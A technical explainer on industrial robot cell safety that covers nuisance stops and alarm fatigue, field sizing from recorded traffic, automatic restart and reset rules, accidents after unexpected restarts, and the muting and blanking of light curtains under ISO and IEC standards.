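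In the factory cell described in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), workers repeatedly made the robot stop or slow down when they came to load or unload material. A neural network uses three-dimensional sensor data to estimate how much of the space around the robot's table is occupied. The robot stops if more than 0.1% of the inner zone is occupied. If only the outer zone, which reaches 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, exceeds that threshold, the robot slows to 70% of its normal speed. The monitor measures only how full each zone is, so a worker who reaches into the inner zone stops the robot even when the arm is not nearby. The monitor is a research prototype without safety certification.

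### How a perfect sensor can be wrong 98% of the time

Suppose people enter the protective field 200 times in a shift, and 4 of those times the person would have reached the moving arm. Even if the scanner detects every entry and never reacts to dust, it stops the robot 196 times when nobody is in danger. So 98% of the stops are unnecessary, although the sensor works correctly every time.

If dust caused another 10 stops, 206 of 210 would be unnecessary, which is still 98%. A scanner that ignores dust would therefore hardly change what operators experience. An operator who sees 20 random stops has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none that protected anyone.

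The scanner's measured accuracy depends on what an engineer counts. If every second of an eight-hour shift counts as a separate decision, the scanner was right 99.3% of the time, but only 2% of its stops were valid. The share of alerts that are valid is called the *positive predictive value*.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe this problem in *Separation Management*, their assessment at the US Federal Aviation Administration of software that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The software met their accuracy threshold when they counted every time it had correctly given no warning, and failed when they counted none of those times.

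Air traffic control also provides counts from real operations. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en-route centres were nuisances. They based this partly on how often controllers responded, so the estimate may include some valid alerts that controllers wrongly ignored. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers a system for upper airspace in West Africa, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false (99.4%, though the paper gives 99.9%). So a false-alarm rate of 98% in a robot cell would not be extraordinary.

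### How people respond to alarms that are usually false

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, and the others responded to all of them or to none. If only 2% of alarms were true, workers who behaved like the majority would act on one in fifty, though the lowest rate the experiment tested was 25%.

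Researchers distinguish *compliance* (acting when an alarm sounds) from *reliance* (trusting that all is well when it is silent). *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains that false alarms reduce compliance, the "cry-wolf" effect, while missed events reduce reliance. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event, so most alarms are false, and operators may then trust the system less and respond later or less often.

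In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received at least one false warning of an emergency vehicle moved over less promptly than drivers who had received only true ones, and it made no difference whether they had received one false warning or two.

But other studies found no such effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 real conflict alerts, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and their aircraft lost the required separation no more often. Controllers often acted before the alert, which suggests they were watching the traffic themselves and didn't depend on the alerts.

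The laboratory evidence is mixed too. In a simulated baggage-screening task from the doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, people had an aid that was right 95% of the time, and there was no evidence that false alarms harmed performance more than misses did. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. Rein and colleagues combined 12 studies and found that automated aids tended to help people once they were right more than about 65% of the time, though that threshold was very uncertain (39 to 72%). They found no statistically reliable link between performance and either the false alarm rate or the share of valid alerts.

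The most recent broad review of alert fatigue comes from medicine, where software warns doctors about problems such as drugs that interact badly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. Most counted alerts, or the share that doctors overrode or accepted. Only three reported how often doctors overrode alerts inappropriately, which is what matters for safety, because dismissing an irrelevant alert is not a mistake. They propose measuring fatigue as a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

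Their point also applies to robot cells. A worker may bypass a scanner because it has stopped the robot needlessly hundreds of times or because they misjudge how dangerous that arm is. A count of bypasses doesn't distinguish these causes, and fewer stops would help only with the first.

The air traffic result is encouraging for robot cells in one respect, because workers, like controllers, can watch the hazard directly. But a worker can't see that a planner is about to send a bad command, while controllers know roughly where an aircraft is heading.

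### From ignoring an alarm to disabling it

A worker can't ignore a protective stop, because the robot stops whether or not anyone believes there is a danger. The laboratory results apply directly only to signals that people have to act on, such as a yellow light that means "step back". To avoid protective stops, a worker has to disable the safeguard or have somebody shrink its protective field.

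The 1995 numbers are hard to apply to bypassing a scanner because the students could decide about each alarm separately. A worker who bypasses a scanner decides once, and the bypass then covers the 4 dangerous entries in each shift as well as the 196 harmless ones. Bypassing also takes effort and may bring a reprimand, which should make it rarer than ignoring an alarm. But a stop interrupts production, so the motive to bypass is stronger.

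Smoke alarms are a closer comparison, because people often silence them by removing the battery. *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?* (Yang, Jones and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomized trial in rural Iowa that analysed the alarm nearest the kitchen in 628 homes. Each home received either ionization alarms, which react strongly to the small particles from cooking, or photoelectric alarms, which react less. The researchers returned after 12 and 42 months and tested each alarm by spraying it with chemical smoke.

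| At 42 months | Ionization | Photoelectric |
|---|---|---|
| Households reporting a nuisance alarm in the past year | 25.6% | 13.3% |
| Alarms that still worked | 80.0% | 86.4% |

The type with about half as many nuisance alarms was 6.4 percentage points more likely to be working (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 12.2). Alarms with a reported nuisance alarm had about half the odds of still working. For example, if 86% of the alarms without a reported nuisance alarm worked, about 75% of those with one would. The most common fault was a missing battery, which accounted for 40 of the 105 alarms that didn't work.

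Only the comparison between alarm types was randomized. Households with more nuisance alarms may differ in other ways, such as how they cook or how much they care about fire safety. Some of the failures were also due to neglect, since long-life lithium batteries made a larger difference (7.9 points) than the type of alarm. The error could also go in the other direction, because an alarm that somebody disabled in the second year couldn't produce nuisance alarms in the fourth.

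Studies of home smoke alarms also link false alarms to disabled devices. Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman, in *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes*, found that ionization alarms had more than eight times the false-alarm rate of photoelectric alarms. Residents had disconnected 19% of the ionization alarms and 4% of the photoelectric ones, though these percentages represent only eleven alarms and two. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements* reports that nuisance alarms grew more frequent over time in a Cape Town project, and that many households removed the devices.

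Workplaces can have the same problem. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes the sinking of a fishing boat off Scotland in April 2016, in which three men drowned. The crew had switched off the boat's flood alarm because it had so often woken them for no reason.

This makes it plausible that nuisance trips lead people to disable robot safeguards, but it doesn't show how often. Nobody supervises a kitchen, and removing a battery takes seconds, while changing a scanner's field may require a password. DGUV's survey is another reason for caution, because only 14.9% of respondents thought that people frequently or permanently defeat protective devices such as light barriers and pressure mats, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. DGUV explains that people generally find protective devices less of a hindrance. If nuisance trips were the main cause of defeat, people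 would probably defeat the devices that produce them more often than guards, although a survey like this would probably miss a scanner field that somebody had quietly made smaller.

### Choosing a field size from recorded traffic

Bajrami and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPA looked for a legitimate way to resize the field. They argue that neither the largest nor the smallest permitted field is necessarily the most productive. A large field lets the arm move fast, but people walking past often enter it and stop the arm. People rarely enter a small field, but the arm has to move more slowly or brake harder.

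The researchers proposed cutting the field in one of their cells from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. By the distance formula, this would lower the arm's permitted speed from 1.76 to 1.39 metres per second, assuming the same reaction time, braking and allowance as in the earlier example. To keep the higher speed, the arm would have to brake at 7.8 metres per second squared instead of 5. A small arm might manage that, but a large palletizing robot could damage its drives or throw its load.

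The best size for the safety zone depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the integrator commissions the cell. The researchers therefore mounted a depth camera at each cell and recorded for several shifts. Their software tracked each person's position on the floor plan and labelled them as working at the cell or as unrelated traffic. People spent most of their time in a compact area in front of the fixture, and large parts of the safety zone were nearly always empty.

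The software then replayed the recorded walks against each possible field and counted the stops that each would have caused. Because every field faced the same traffic, a busy shift couldn't favour one over another. The recommended field is the one with the lowest value of

cost = c_s λ + c_p (1 − v/v_nom)

Here λ is the rate of stops in the replay, c_s is the production time lost to one stop, v is the highest speed the field permits, v_nom is the arm's normal speed, and c_p is the penalty for running slowly. The calculation chooses only among fields that satisfy the separation formula and therefore protect people.

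An invented example shows the trade-off between the two terms. Suppose production loses 15 seconds for each stop and 10 minutes per shift for every 10% reduction in the arm's speed. The replay gives 200, 60 and 20 stops for the three fields below, and the arm is the same as in the earlier example. The last column assumes an aisle with a fifth of the traffic.

| Field | Permitted speed | Lost to stops | Lost to slower speed | Total per shift | Total in a quiet aisle |
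|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 m | 2.0 m/s | 50 min | 0 min | 50 min | 10 min |
| 1.50 m | 1.47 m/s | 15 min | 27 min | 42 min | 30 min |
| 1.00 m | 0.8 m/s | 5 min | 60 min | 65 min | 61 min |

The middle field works best in the busy aisle and the largest field works best in the quiet aisle, so copying a setting from one cell to another can make things worse. Bajrami and colleagues found that traffic differed noticeably between their two cells, although the cells were similar in size and equipment.

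The replay assumes that people would walk the same routes whatever the size of the field. If they kept their distance because of the old field, they may come closer to a smaller one, and the replay would then count too few stops. The extra stops would reduce production but wouldn't make the field unsafe. Camera errors can't make it unsafe either, because the camera has no connection to the safety chain and an engineer reviews each proposal. The companies insisted on that separation before they allowed the camera into a working cell.

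Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The researchers couldn't publish the full data because of confidentiality agreements, and they give no figure for each cell and no comparison with cells left unchanged. They call their results indicative, which is fair for a sample of two. They also don't describe how the companies put the new fields into service, which matters because both companies hesitated to reopen an accepted safety concept.

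No other company agreed to a trial, and the two participants took considerable persuasion, partly because of worries about data protection. The researchers conclude that a gain of about 9% isn't enough incentive by itself. They suggest choosing the field at the planning stage, when there is no accepted concept to change. That would avoid a second risk assessment, but a new cell has no recorded traffic to replay, so its planner would have to borrow recordings or estimate the traffic.

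### Other ways to avoid unnecessary stops

Extra sweeps help a scanner ignore dust but lengthen its reaction time. If a sweep takes 40 milliseconds, two more add 80 milliseconds. At 2.0 metres per second, the required distance grows from 1.96 to 2.25 metres. The arm stops less often for dust, but the longer distance makes it stop more often for passers-by.

Better sensor placement can shrink the monitored area without changing the formula. *Robot Safety Monitoring using Programmable Light Curtains* (2024) describes two devices that together monitor four robots, with curtains of light that follow each robot more closely than an ordinary scanner field does. The curtains must still stay some distance from the robot, because it needed about 0.3 seconds to stop. A person walks 48 centimetres in that time, and detection takes additional time. Dark objects reflect less of the laser light and are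 harder to detect, which would be a concern with workers in dark overalls.

Moving the walkway is probably the safest remedy, because it leaves the field, the sensor and the arm's speed unchanged. But the new route can lead people past another hazard, or they may ignore it if it's longer. Barriers that steer people can also leave a gap. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) simulated a cell with fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain, and introduced design flaws that created three collision hazards. An integrator could use such a simulation to check a changed layout, including sensor delays and the robot's stopping time, before anyone walks through it.

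Asked what helps most to prevent the defeat of safeguards, 72.4% of respondents to DGUV's survey chose intelligent safeguards, a category that includes controls that detect a bypass and cameras that distinguish people from machinery. A camera that ignores forklifts and boxes would prevent some stops, though muting does this more simply for pallets. It would not help with the 196 harmless entries in the example, because people made all of them.

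To prevent those stops, the software would have to recognize who is only passing. Suppose it ignores 95% of passers-by and stops for 95% of people in danger. Stops would fall from 200 to about 14 per shift, and operators would surely be happier. But about 10 of the 14 would still be unnecessary, and the software would fail to stop for a person in danger about once every five shifts. To reduce those failures to one a year, at 250 shifts a year, it would have to stop for 99.9% of people in danger.

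## Restarting after a stop without a manual reset

Even if the robot has to stop for every passer-by, each stop can be shorter. Some cells restart as soon as the protective field clears, without anyone pressing a reset button. This is safe only if the whole cell is empty whenever the field is.

### What a shorter stop saves

Suppose the scanner stops the robot 200 times in an eight-hour shift, as in the earlier example, and each stop takes 20 seconds with a manual reset. The robot stands still for 67 minutes, about 14% of the shift. If it restarts by itself and each stop takes 4 seconds, it loses 13 minutes, less than 3%. To save as much time while keeping the manual reset, the factory would have to cut the stops from 200 to 40.

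In this example, somebody needs the other 16 seconds to walk to the button, look into the cell, reset the safeguards and start the program. Automatic restart saves those 16 seconds on every stop, however long the person stays inside. A passer-by then stops the robot for 4 seconds instead of 20, but a worker who spends a minute straightening a box still stops it for about 64 seconds, down from 80.

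A manual reset can also take much longer than 20 seconds, because the person who caused the stop may walk on without noticing it. If operators take an extra three minutes to notice the idle robot in 20 of the 200 stops, the lost time rises from 67 to 127 minutes.

### Clearing the signal, resetting and starting

Three things have to happen before a stopped robot moves again. First, once the scanner no longer detects a leg in its protective field, it switches its output signals back on, which clears the stop signal. The field is then empty, but someone could still be elsewhere in the cell. Second, a person confirms with a *manual reset* that nobody is inside, and the safety controller allows motion again. Third, a start command runs the program.

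ISO 13849-1 has traditionally separated the reset from the start command. The reset must not move anything by itself and only lets the controls accept that command. Under IEC 60204-1, releasing the emergency stop button likewise permits a restart but must not cause one. A machine also must not start by itself when power returns after a cut, if that could endanger someone. ISO 14118 covers unexpected start-up in general, including start-up caused by a change at a sensor or the return of power.

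A *restart interlock* keeps the robot stopped until somebody resets it. Integrators can switch it off in the settings of many scanners and safety controllers. With the interlock off, if the robot's program keeps requesting motion during the stop, the arm carries out the planner's next command as soon as the field clears.

According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed the requirements on restart interlocks and resets. The contents list in CEN's edition of Part 2 shows about a page of requirements on them, a short clause on safeguarding against unexpected restart, and a two-page annex on implementation that is only informative. As with ISO 13855, Part 2 cites specific editions of ISO 13849-1 (2023), ISO 14118 (2017), and IEC 60204-1 (2016, with its 2021 amendment).

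### Where the reset button goes

The scanner can't detect a worker who crouches behind a full pallet, so only someone who looks into the cell can prevent the robot from restarting while that worker is inside.

Earlier editions of ISO 13849-1 require the manual reset button to be outside the cell, with a view of the whole danger zone, so that nobody can press it from inside or without being able to see the zone. Pressing it must be a deliberate action, and it must work only if all the safeguards are working. If part of the zone isn't visible from the button, the cell needs a special reset procedure. For example, a worker first presses a button in the hidden corner, which forces them to go there and look, and then has a few seconds to leave and press the button outside.

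Remote access gives people another way to restart a robot without looking at it. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, written before the new edition appeared, explains that only one control station may be active at a time, including stations for remote access. A technician at a remote desk therefore can't start the robot while a colleague is controlling it at the cell.

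Even a well-placed reset button protects people only if the person pressing it checks the cell. Suppose people press it 200 times a shift for 250 shifts a year, someone else is still in the cell once in every thousand presses, and the person at the button overlooks them one time in 20. Over those 50,000 presses, the robot would restart with somebody inside two or three times a year. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns in its technical manual that people who feel rushed to resume production may fail to notice where other workers are. Requiring a reset after every passer-by makes such oversights more likely, because people find the cell empty nearly every time they look.

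### When a robot may restart by itself

The EU Machinery Directive allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention, provided this creates no hazard. It also requires either that an operator at the controls can make sure nobody is in the danger zone or that the control system prevents a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people enough time to get out or prevent the start.

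In practice, automatic restart is acceptable if sensors monitor the whole danger zone, or if nobody can pass through the sensor's field and remain behind it. The table applies this test to several possible entrances to the palletizing cell.

| Entrance | Can somebody be inside while the sensor reports "clear"? | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Door in the fence | Yes, if the door closes behind them | Manual reset |
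| Light curtain across a walk-through gap | Yes, once they have passed the beams | Manual reset, or a second sensor that covers the floor inside |
| Light curtain on a small opening that admits only an arm | No, because withdrawing the arm clears the beams | Automatic possible |
| Scanner covering a strip at the edge of the cell | Yes, beyond the strip | Manual reset |
| Scanners covering the whole floor | No, if there are no gaps | Automatic possible |

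Large robots rarely meet the condition that nobody can remain behind the field, because their curtains have to be far away. The arm in the earlier example takes 0.6 seconds to stop, and a person walks 0.96 metres in that time. A curtain across a gap large enough to walk through must therefore stand at least 0.96 metres from the arm's reach, which leaves room for a person in between. A small machine that stops in a tenth of a second can have its curtain much closer, perhaps too close for anyone to fit behind it.

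Pallets and fixtures make it hard for a scanner to cover the whole floor. The scanner treats any object in its protective field as an intrusion, so the integrator has to draw the field around them, and they also block the laser. A full pallet 1.2 metres wide, standing 2 metres from the scanner, hides a strip 2.4 metres wide at a distance of 4 metres. A worker walking behind the pallet first stops the robot, but once the worker is hidden, automatic restart sets the robot moving again. A second scanner on the opposite side can cover the hidden strip. Neither scanner would detect a worker who has climbed onto the conveyor, above the plane they scan.

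A person can also lean in with their legs outside the field. People are more likely to do this when the robot is standing still, for instance to grab a box that fell near the edge. If the integrator assumed that hands reach only 0.2 metres past the field, an outstretched arm is well inside the danger zone when the robot restarts. A two-second pause with a warning light or sound before the robot moves gives the person time to pull back, and adds less than seven minutes over 200 stops.

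### Standing still with the power on

The figure of 4 seconds per stop holds only if the robot can restart immediately. A monitored standstill makes this possible because the motors keep their power while the safety layer checks that the arm stays still. When the field clears, the arm continues from where it paused.

After a stop that removes power, the controller has to re-energize the drives and release the brakes. If the arm left its path while braking, someone may also have to move it back slowly before the program can continue. If re-energizing alone takes 6 seconds, each stop would take 10 seconds even with an automatic restart, and 200 stops would take 33 minutes instead of 13. Keeping the power on would account for about 20 of the 53 minutes saved in the original example, and removing the button would account for the rest.

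Whether a robot keeps its power during a stop and whether it needs a manual reset to restart are separate design decisions. A robot in a monitored standstill can wait for a manual reset, and a robot that has lost power can restart automatically if the cell's sensors allow it.

Monitoring doesn't prevent all movement, since a drive fault or a stray command can push the arm before the safety layer reacts. If the arm accelerates at a rate a for the safety layer's response time T, then brakes at the same rate, it travels aT² in total, half of it while braking. At 5 metres per second squared, that is 5 centimetres for a response time of 0.1 seconds and 20 centimetres for 0.2 seconds. Five centimetres is enough to crush a hand between the gripper and a pallet. A drive fault can't move an arm that has no power, although the arm can still sag if a brake slips.

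The Machinery Directive calls a stop that leaves the power on an operational stop, and requires the machine to monitor and maintain it. CEN matches the clause on monitored standstill in Part 2 to this requirement.

A robot in a monitored standstill also looks the same as one that is switched off. A lamp can show the difference, but only to people who know what the colours mean.

### Defeating the reset

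A worker who is tired of walking to the reset button can tape it down. If the controller checks only whether the button is pressed, the robot then restarts every time the field clears, even though the integrator chose a manual reset because someone could be standing inside. Under the traditional wording of ISO 13849-1, the controls may accept a reset only when somebody releases the button, so the robot stays stopped if the button is taped down.

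Someone can also install a second button inside the fence, or put the original where a person inside can reach it through the mesh. An inspector can see either change. Switching off the restart interlock in software leaves no visible sign, but safety controllers calculate a checksum, a short code that changes when anyone alters the settings. OSHA recommends comparing the checksum with its value at the last inspection.

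### Accidents after unexpected restarts

In one accident described in OSHA's technical manual, a worker from a service company cleaned the reflector of a light beam while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its program, and the robot struck the worker. OSHA lists insufficient safeguarding and the failure to consider lockout as possible causes. In lockout, workers cut the power and padlock the switch so that nobody can turn it back on.

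OSHA doesn't say whether the beam protected people or detected workpieces. If it detected workpieces, the reset rules would not have helped, because they apply only after a protective stop. A robot waiting for a box needs no reset and moves when its sensor detects a box. Somebody standing beside it is safe only if entering the cell has already triggered a protective stop.

A fatal accident at the car-parts maker Ajin USA in Cusseta, Alabama, also began with a sensor fault. According to OSHA (2016), the assembly line stopped on 18 June 2016, and a 20-year-old machine operator went into a robot station with three co-workers to clear the fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. She died the next day, according to *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a decision by a judge at OSHRC, the independent commission that reviews OSHA's citations.

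The company pleaded guilty to wilfully violating an OSHA standard. It had to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution to the operator's estate, according to OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020). OSHA also cited it for 51 violations, 48 of them wilful, and the commission affirmed citations in the case in 2023.

Other people can restart a robot by accident. In another case from OSHA's manual, a worker tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. OSHA points out that turning on the power isn't supposed to make a robot move. In a case from an OSHA presentation, a robot completed an automated cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail.

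These cases don't show how often automatic restart injures people, or whether it is more dangerous than a manual reset. OSHA's manual gives neither the dates of its examples nor the number of robots in use. It cites studies from Sweden and Japan which indicated that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, for instance during installation, testing or maintenance. In those jobs people are often inside the cell, where the scanner at its edge can't protect them from a restart.

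For maintenance, OSHA refers to its lockout rules and calls for manual mode if the robot's power has to stay on. Lockout protects someone clearing a fault better than a reset button does, because it doesn't depend on a colleague looking into the cell. But if lockout takes three minutes and the fault takes ten seconds to fix, workers have a reason to skip it. Integrators can avoid some entries into the cell by mounting sensors and reflectors where people can clean and adjust them from outside the fence.

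## Muting and blanking of light curtains

Automatic restart shortens each stop but doesn't prevent it. In a cell where the robot unloads pallets, a conveyor may bring in 100 of them per shift, and a pallet trips a light curtain just as a person does. If each pallet stopped the arm for 20 seconds, the cell would lose 33 minutes a shift. *Muting* avoids these stops by automatically suspending the curtain while a pallet passes. *Blanking* is for objects that have to stay in the opening, such as a bracket or the edge of a conveyor. The integrator sets some beams to ignore the object, and the rest keep working.

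Muting and blanking both leave a gap in protection on purpose, so they are easy to confuse with defeat. The designer of a muted curtain, however, has planned the gap, tied it to conditions and provided other protection while it lasts. According to SICK's *Functional safety*, ISO 13849-1 defines muting as a "temporary automatic suspension" of a safety function by the safety-related control system. A worker who holds a cardboard box in front of the muting sensors to get past the curtain uses the same function, but this is defeat because there is no pallet.

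Three standards apply to muting and blanking. ISO 13849-1 covers the control system, and its 2023 edition deals with muting in clause 5.2.2.6, according to a comparison by IBF. CEN (2023) gave national bodies until May 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. IEC 61496-1 covers the curtain itself, and IEC 62046 covers its use on a machine. In 2018, IEC 62046 replaced a technical specification, IEC TS 62046, updating the requirements for muting and blanking and adding an annex on sensor layouts.

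### One pallet passes the curtain

Muting usually relies on extra sensors, often simple light beams across the conveyor. Suppose two beams stand 45 and 15 centimetres in front of the curtain, two more stand the same distances behind it, and a loaded pallet 1.2 metres long arrives at 0.2 metres per second.

| Time | Position of the pallet | Curtain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Front reaches sensor 1 | Active |
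| 1.5 s | Front reaches sensor 2 | Muting starts |
| 2.25 s | Front enters the curtain | Muted |
| 4.5 s | Front reaches sensor 4, so the pallet covers all four | Muted |
| 6.0 s | Tail clears sensor 1 | Muted |
| 8.25 s | Tail leaves the curtain | Muted |
| 9.0 s | Tail clears sensor 3 | Active again |

This follows the logic in PLCnext's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, which describes a ready-made muting program for an industrial controller. The second sensor has to respond within a set time of the first, perhaps 2 seconds here. If it responds late, or the sensors respond in the wrong order, the curtain stays active and the pallet stops the arm by interrupting it. Someone must then remove the cause and press a reset button. The pallet must also be longer than the 90 centimetres between the outermost sensors, or it will release the first pair before it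 covers the second.

IEC 61496-1, as ABB quotes it in the help pages for its controllers, requires at least two independent, hard-wired muting signals, so one stuck sensor can't mute the curtain. Muting must end when the first of these signals changes, and its end must not depend only on the curtain becoming clear. A 2005 draft of IEC 62046, quoted in ABB's *AC500-S Sicherheitshandbuch, V1.0.1* (2013), adds that muting must not start while the curtain's outputs are off. Otherwise someone could step into the curtain, stop the arm, and then trigger the muting sensors to restart it.

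During the 7.5 seconds of muting, the pallet has to keep people out. DGUV's *Ein- und Auslauföffnungen für Paletten* (2012), an article on pallet openings in packaging machines, states this assumption. It is reasonable when a tall load fills the opening. But in the example the curtain is also muted for 0.75 seconds before the pallet enters it and 0.75 seconds after the pallet leaves. The pallet is within 15 centimetres of the curtain at those times, so the gap is too narrow for a person to get through. If the integrator had put the inner sensors 60 centimetres away, a person could have walked in just ahead of the pallet.

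### Three sensor layouts

The four sensors in the example have parallel beams. The two sensors in each pair have to be far enough apart that a person walking in can't cover both. The controller can check either the timing within each pair or the order in which all four sensors respond. Checking the order gives more evidence that a long object is moving steadily in one direction, but the layout needs space on both sides of the curtain and only works with long loads.

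Two sensors with crossed beams need less space. The beams run diagonally across the opening and cross a little way inside the cell, beyond the curtain. A wide pallet breaks both beams with its front corners before it reaches the curtain. A person is narrower, so at least one beam should stay unbroken until they have stepped into the curtain and stopped the arm. The layout distinguishes goods from people by width, so someone carrying a wide carton in front of them may register as a pallet. The height of the crossing point also matters, because a foot can interrupt the beams, as one drawing in the annex to IEC 62046 shows. Another drawing shows that a person can enter undetected if a clearance exceeds 200 millimetres. The annex also advises against crossed beams in a four-sensor layout with timing control.

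If pallets leave through the opening but never enter, two parallel sensors inside the cell are enough, because people coming from outside can't reach them without interrupting the curtain first. The pallet releases these sensors while its tail is still in the curtain, so muting has to continue until the curtain clears or a four-second timer runs out. At 0.2 metres per second, the pallet travels 80 centimetres in four seconds, so the sensors can be at most 80 centimetres from the curtain. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 6.4 metres in the same time, so the timer shouldn't be the only way for muting to end.

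No layout helps if people can walk in beside the pallet. The article on pallet openings allows up to 230 millimetres between the pallet and the post that holds the light beams, because this is roughly a man's hand span and so is easy to check. A Warehouse News (2026) article on products from the sensor maker Leuze gives the limit in the current standard as 200 millimetres.

A narrow gap creates another hazard, because a heavy pallet can crush somebody against the post. Preventing this takes at least 500 millimetres of clearance, which is wide enough to walk through. DGUV's solution is to fill the wider gap with interlocked swinging doors that stop the machine when somebody pushes them open. Badly placed doors can let a person reach the danger zone in front of the pallet or behind it, and IEC 62046 illustrates two such positions.

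### Time limits, lamps and stuck pallets

Muting needs a maximum duration in case a sensor sticks or somebody covers it. In the example, 10 seconds would leave a margin over the normal 7.5. But if the conveyor often pauses with a pallet in the opening, this limit causes a protective stop every time, and an annoyed technician may raise it to 10 minutes. Somebody who tricks the sensors with a box then has 10 minutes of unprotected access instead of 10 seconds. It is better to pause the timer while the conveyor is stopped, provided the controller has a reliable signal that it has stopped.

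People near the opening also need to know whether the curtain is protecting them. A worker who reaches through an active curtain can expect the robot to stop, but during muting the robot keeps moving. According to ABB's quotation of IEC 61496-1, muting requires a signal or indicator, and some applications need a visible lamp.

If the time limit expires with a pallet halfway through, the curtain stops the machine, and the pallet then keeps the curtain interrupted. Nothing can move until somebody removes the pallet, which may weigh a tonne. The *override* lets a person drive it out with the conveyor while the curtain is still interrupted. PLCnext lists the conditions from the 2008 edition of IEC 62046:

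- The override works only while a muting sensor or the curtain still detects an object, and not if there is another fault.
- A person has to hold down a spring-loaded button or key switch throughout, from a place with a full view of the danger zone and next to an emergency stop.
- It may only allow movements that clear the blockage.
- It ends when the sensors and the curtain are clear, when its own time limit expires, or when an error occurs.

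The 2018 edition still has a clause on mute-dependent override. Its conditions replace the curtain with one attentive person, which is acceptable for a rare event. If the sensors are badly aligned and one pallet in five gets stuck, the operator uses the override 20 times in a shift of 100 pallets and probably stops checking the cell before each one. The sensors may stay misaligned because pallets keep moving. A controller can count the overrides, and a rising count would show that the sensors need adjusting before the override becomes part of normal operation.

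### What blanking does to the safety distance

IEC 62046 defines blanking as a function that lets an object larger than the curtain's resolution stay in the field without causing a stop. The *resolution*, or detection capability, is the size of the smallest object the curtain is sure to detect anywhere in its field.

With *fixed blanking*, the integrator chooses beams that an object such as a bracket will always block. The curtain checks that they stay blocked, so it stops the machine if somebody removes the bracket and leaves a hole. If the bracket is smaller than the blanked area, the integrator has to close the remaining gap mechanically or allow for it when calculating the safety distance.

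*Floating blanking* allows a certain number of neighbouring beams to be interrupted anywhere in the field. This suits a workpiece that moves up and down, such as a metal sheet being bent in a press brake. Some curtains check that the object is always present. Others tolerate small interruptions without this check, which makers also call reduced resolution, so they can't distinguish a metal sheet from a finger.

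Suppose a curtain has beams 10 millimetres apart and a resolution of 14 millimetres. If it tolerates one interrupted beam, an object must be 24 millimetres thick to be sure of breaking two, and the resolution becomes 24 millimetres. With two tolerated beams it becomes 34. A hand can then get further through the curtain before the machine reacts, and the distance has to grow by the allowance

C = 8(d − 14) mm

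where d is the resolution in millimetres. At 14 millimetres the allowance is zero, and at 34 it is 160 millimetres. This is the formula from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 for resolutions up to 40 millimetres. Anything coarser needed 850 millimetres.

The 2024 edition changed this. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) gives a new formula, 12(d − 40) + 208, for resolutions above 40 and up to 55 millimetres, and a value of 850 millimetres for coarser resolutions. Both the old and new formulas give 208 millimetres at a resolution of 40, so the old one evidently still applies below that. The table shows both editions for the earlier arm, which takes 0.6 seconds to stop, while a person covers 0.96 metres.

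| Beams tolerated | Resolution | Allowance, 2010 edition | Allowance, 2024 edition | Distance, 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm | 0.96 m |
| 1 | 24 mm | 80 mm | 80 mm | 1.04 m |
| 2 | 34 mm | 160 mm | 160 mm | 1.12 m |
| 3 | 44 mm | 850 mm | 256 mm | 1.22 m |
| 4 | 54 mm | 850 mm | 376 mm | 1.34 m |
| 5 | 64 mm | 850 mm | 850 mm | 1.81 m |

The new edition requires much less extra distance for moderate blanking, but blanking a fifth beam adds almost half a metre. With a resolution of up to 55 millimetres, a curtain typically detects the upper arm from the elbow, so the allowance only has to cover the forearm and hand. Above 55 millimetres, it can't reliably detect an arm, so the allowance has to cover the whole outstretched arm. DGUV found the same jump for cameras and scanners that monitor a three-dimensional zone. For a system with a response time of 0.3 seconds,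 the required distance was 973 millimetres at a resolution of 55 millimetres and 1,450 millimetres at a resolution of 70 millimetres.

The 2024 edition also uses the term *effective* detection capability, which ISO 13855 defines as the limit the integrator sets. A curtain sold with a 14-millimetre resolution no longer counts as a 14-millimetre curtain once somebody switches on floating blanking.

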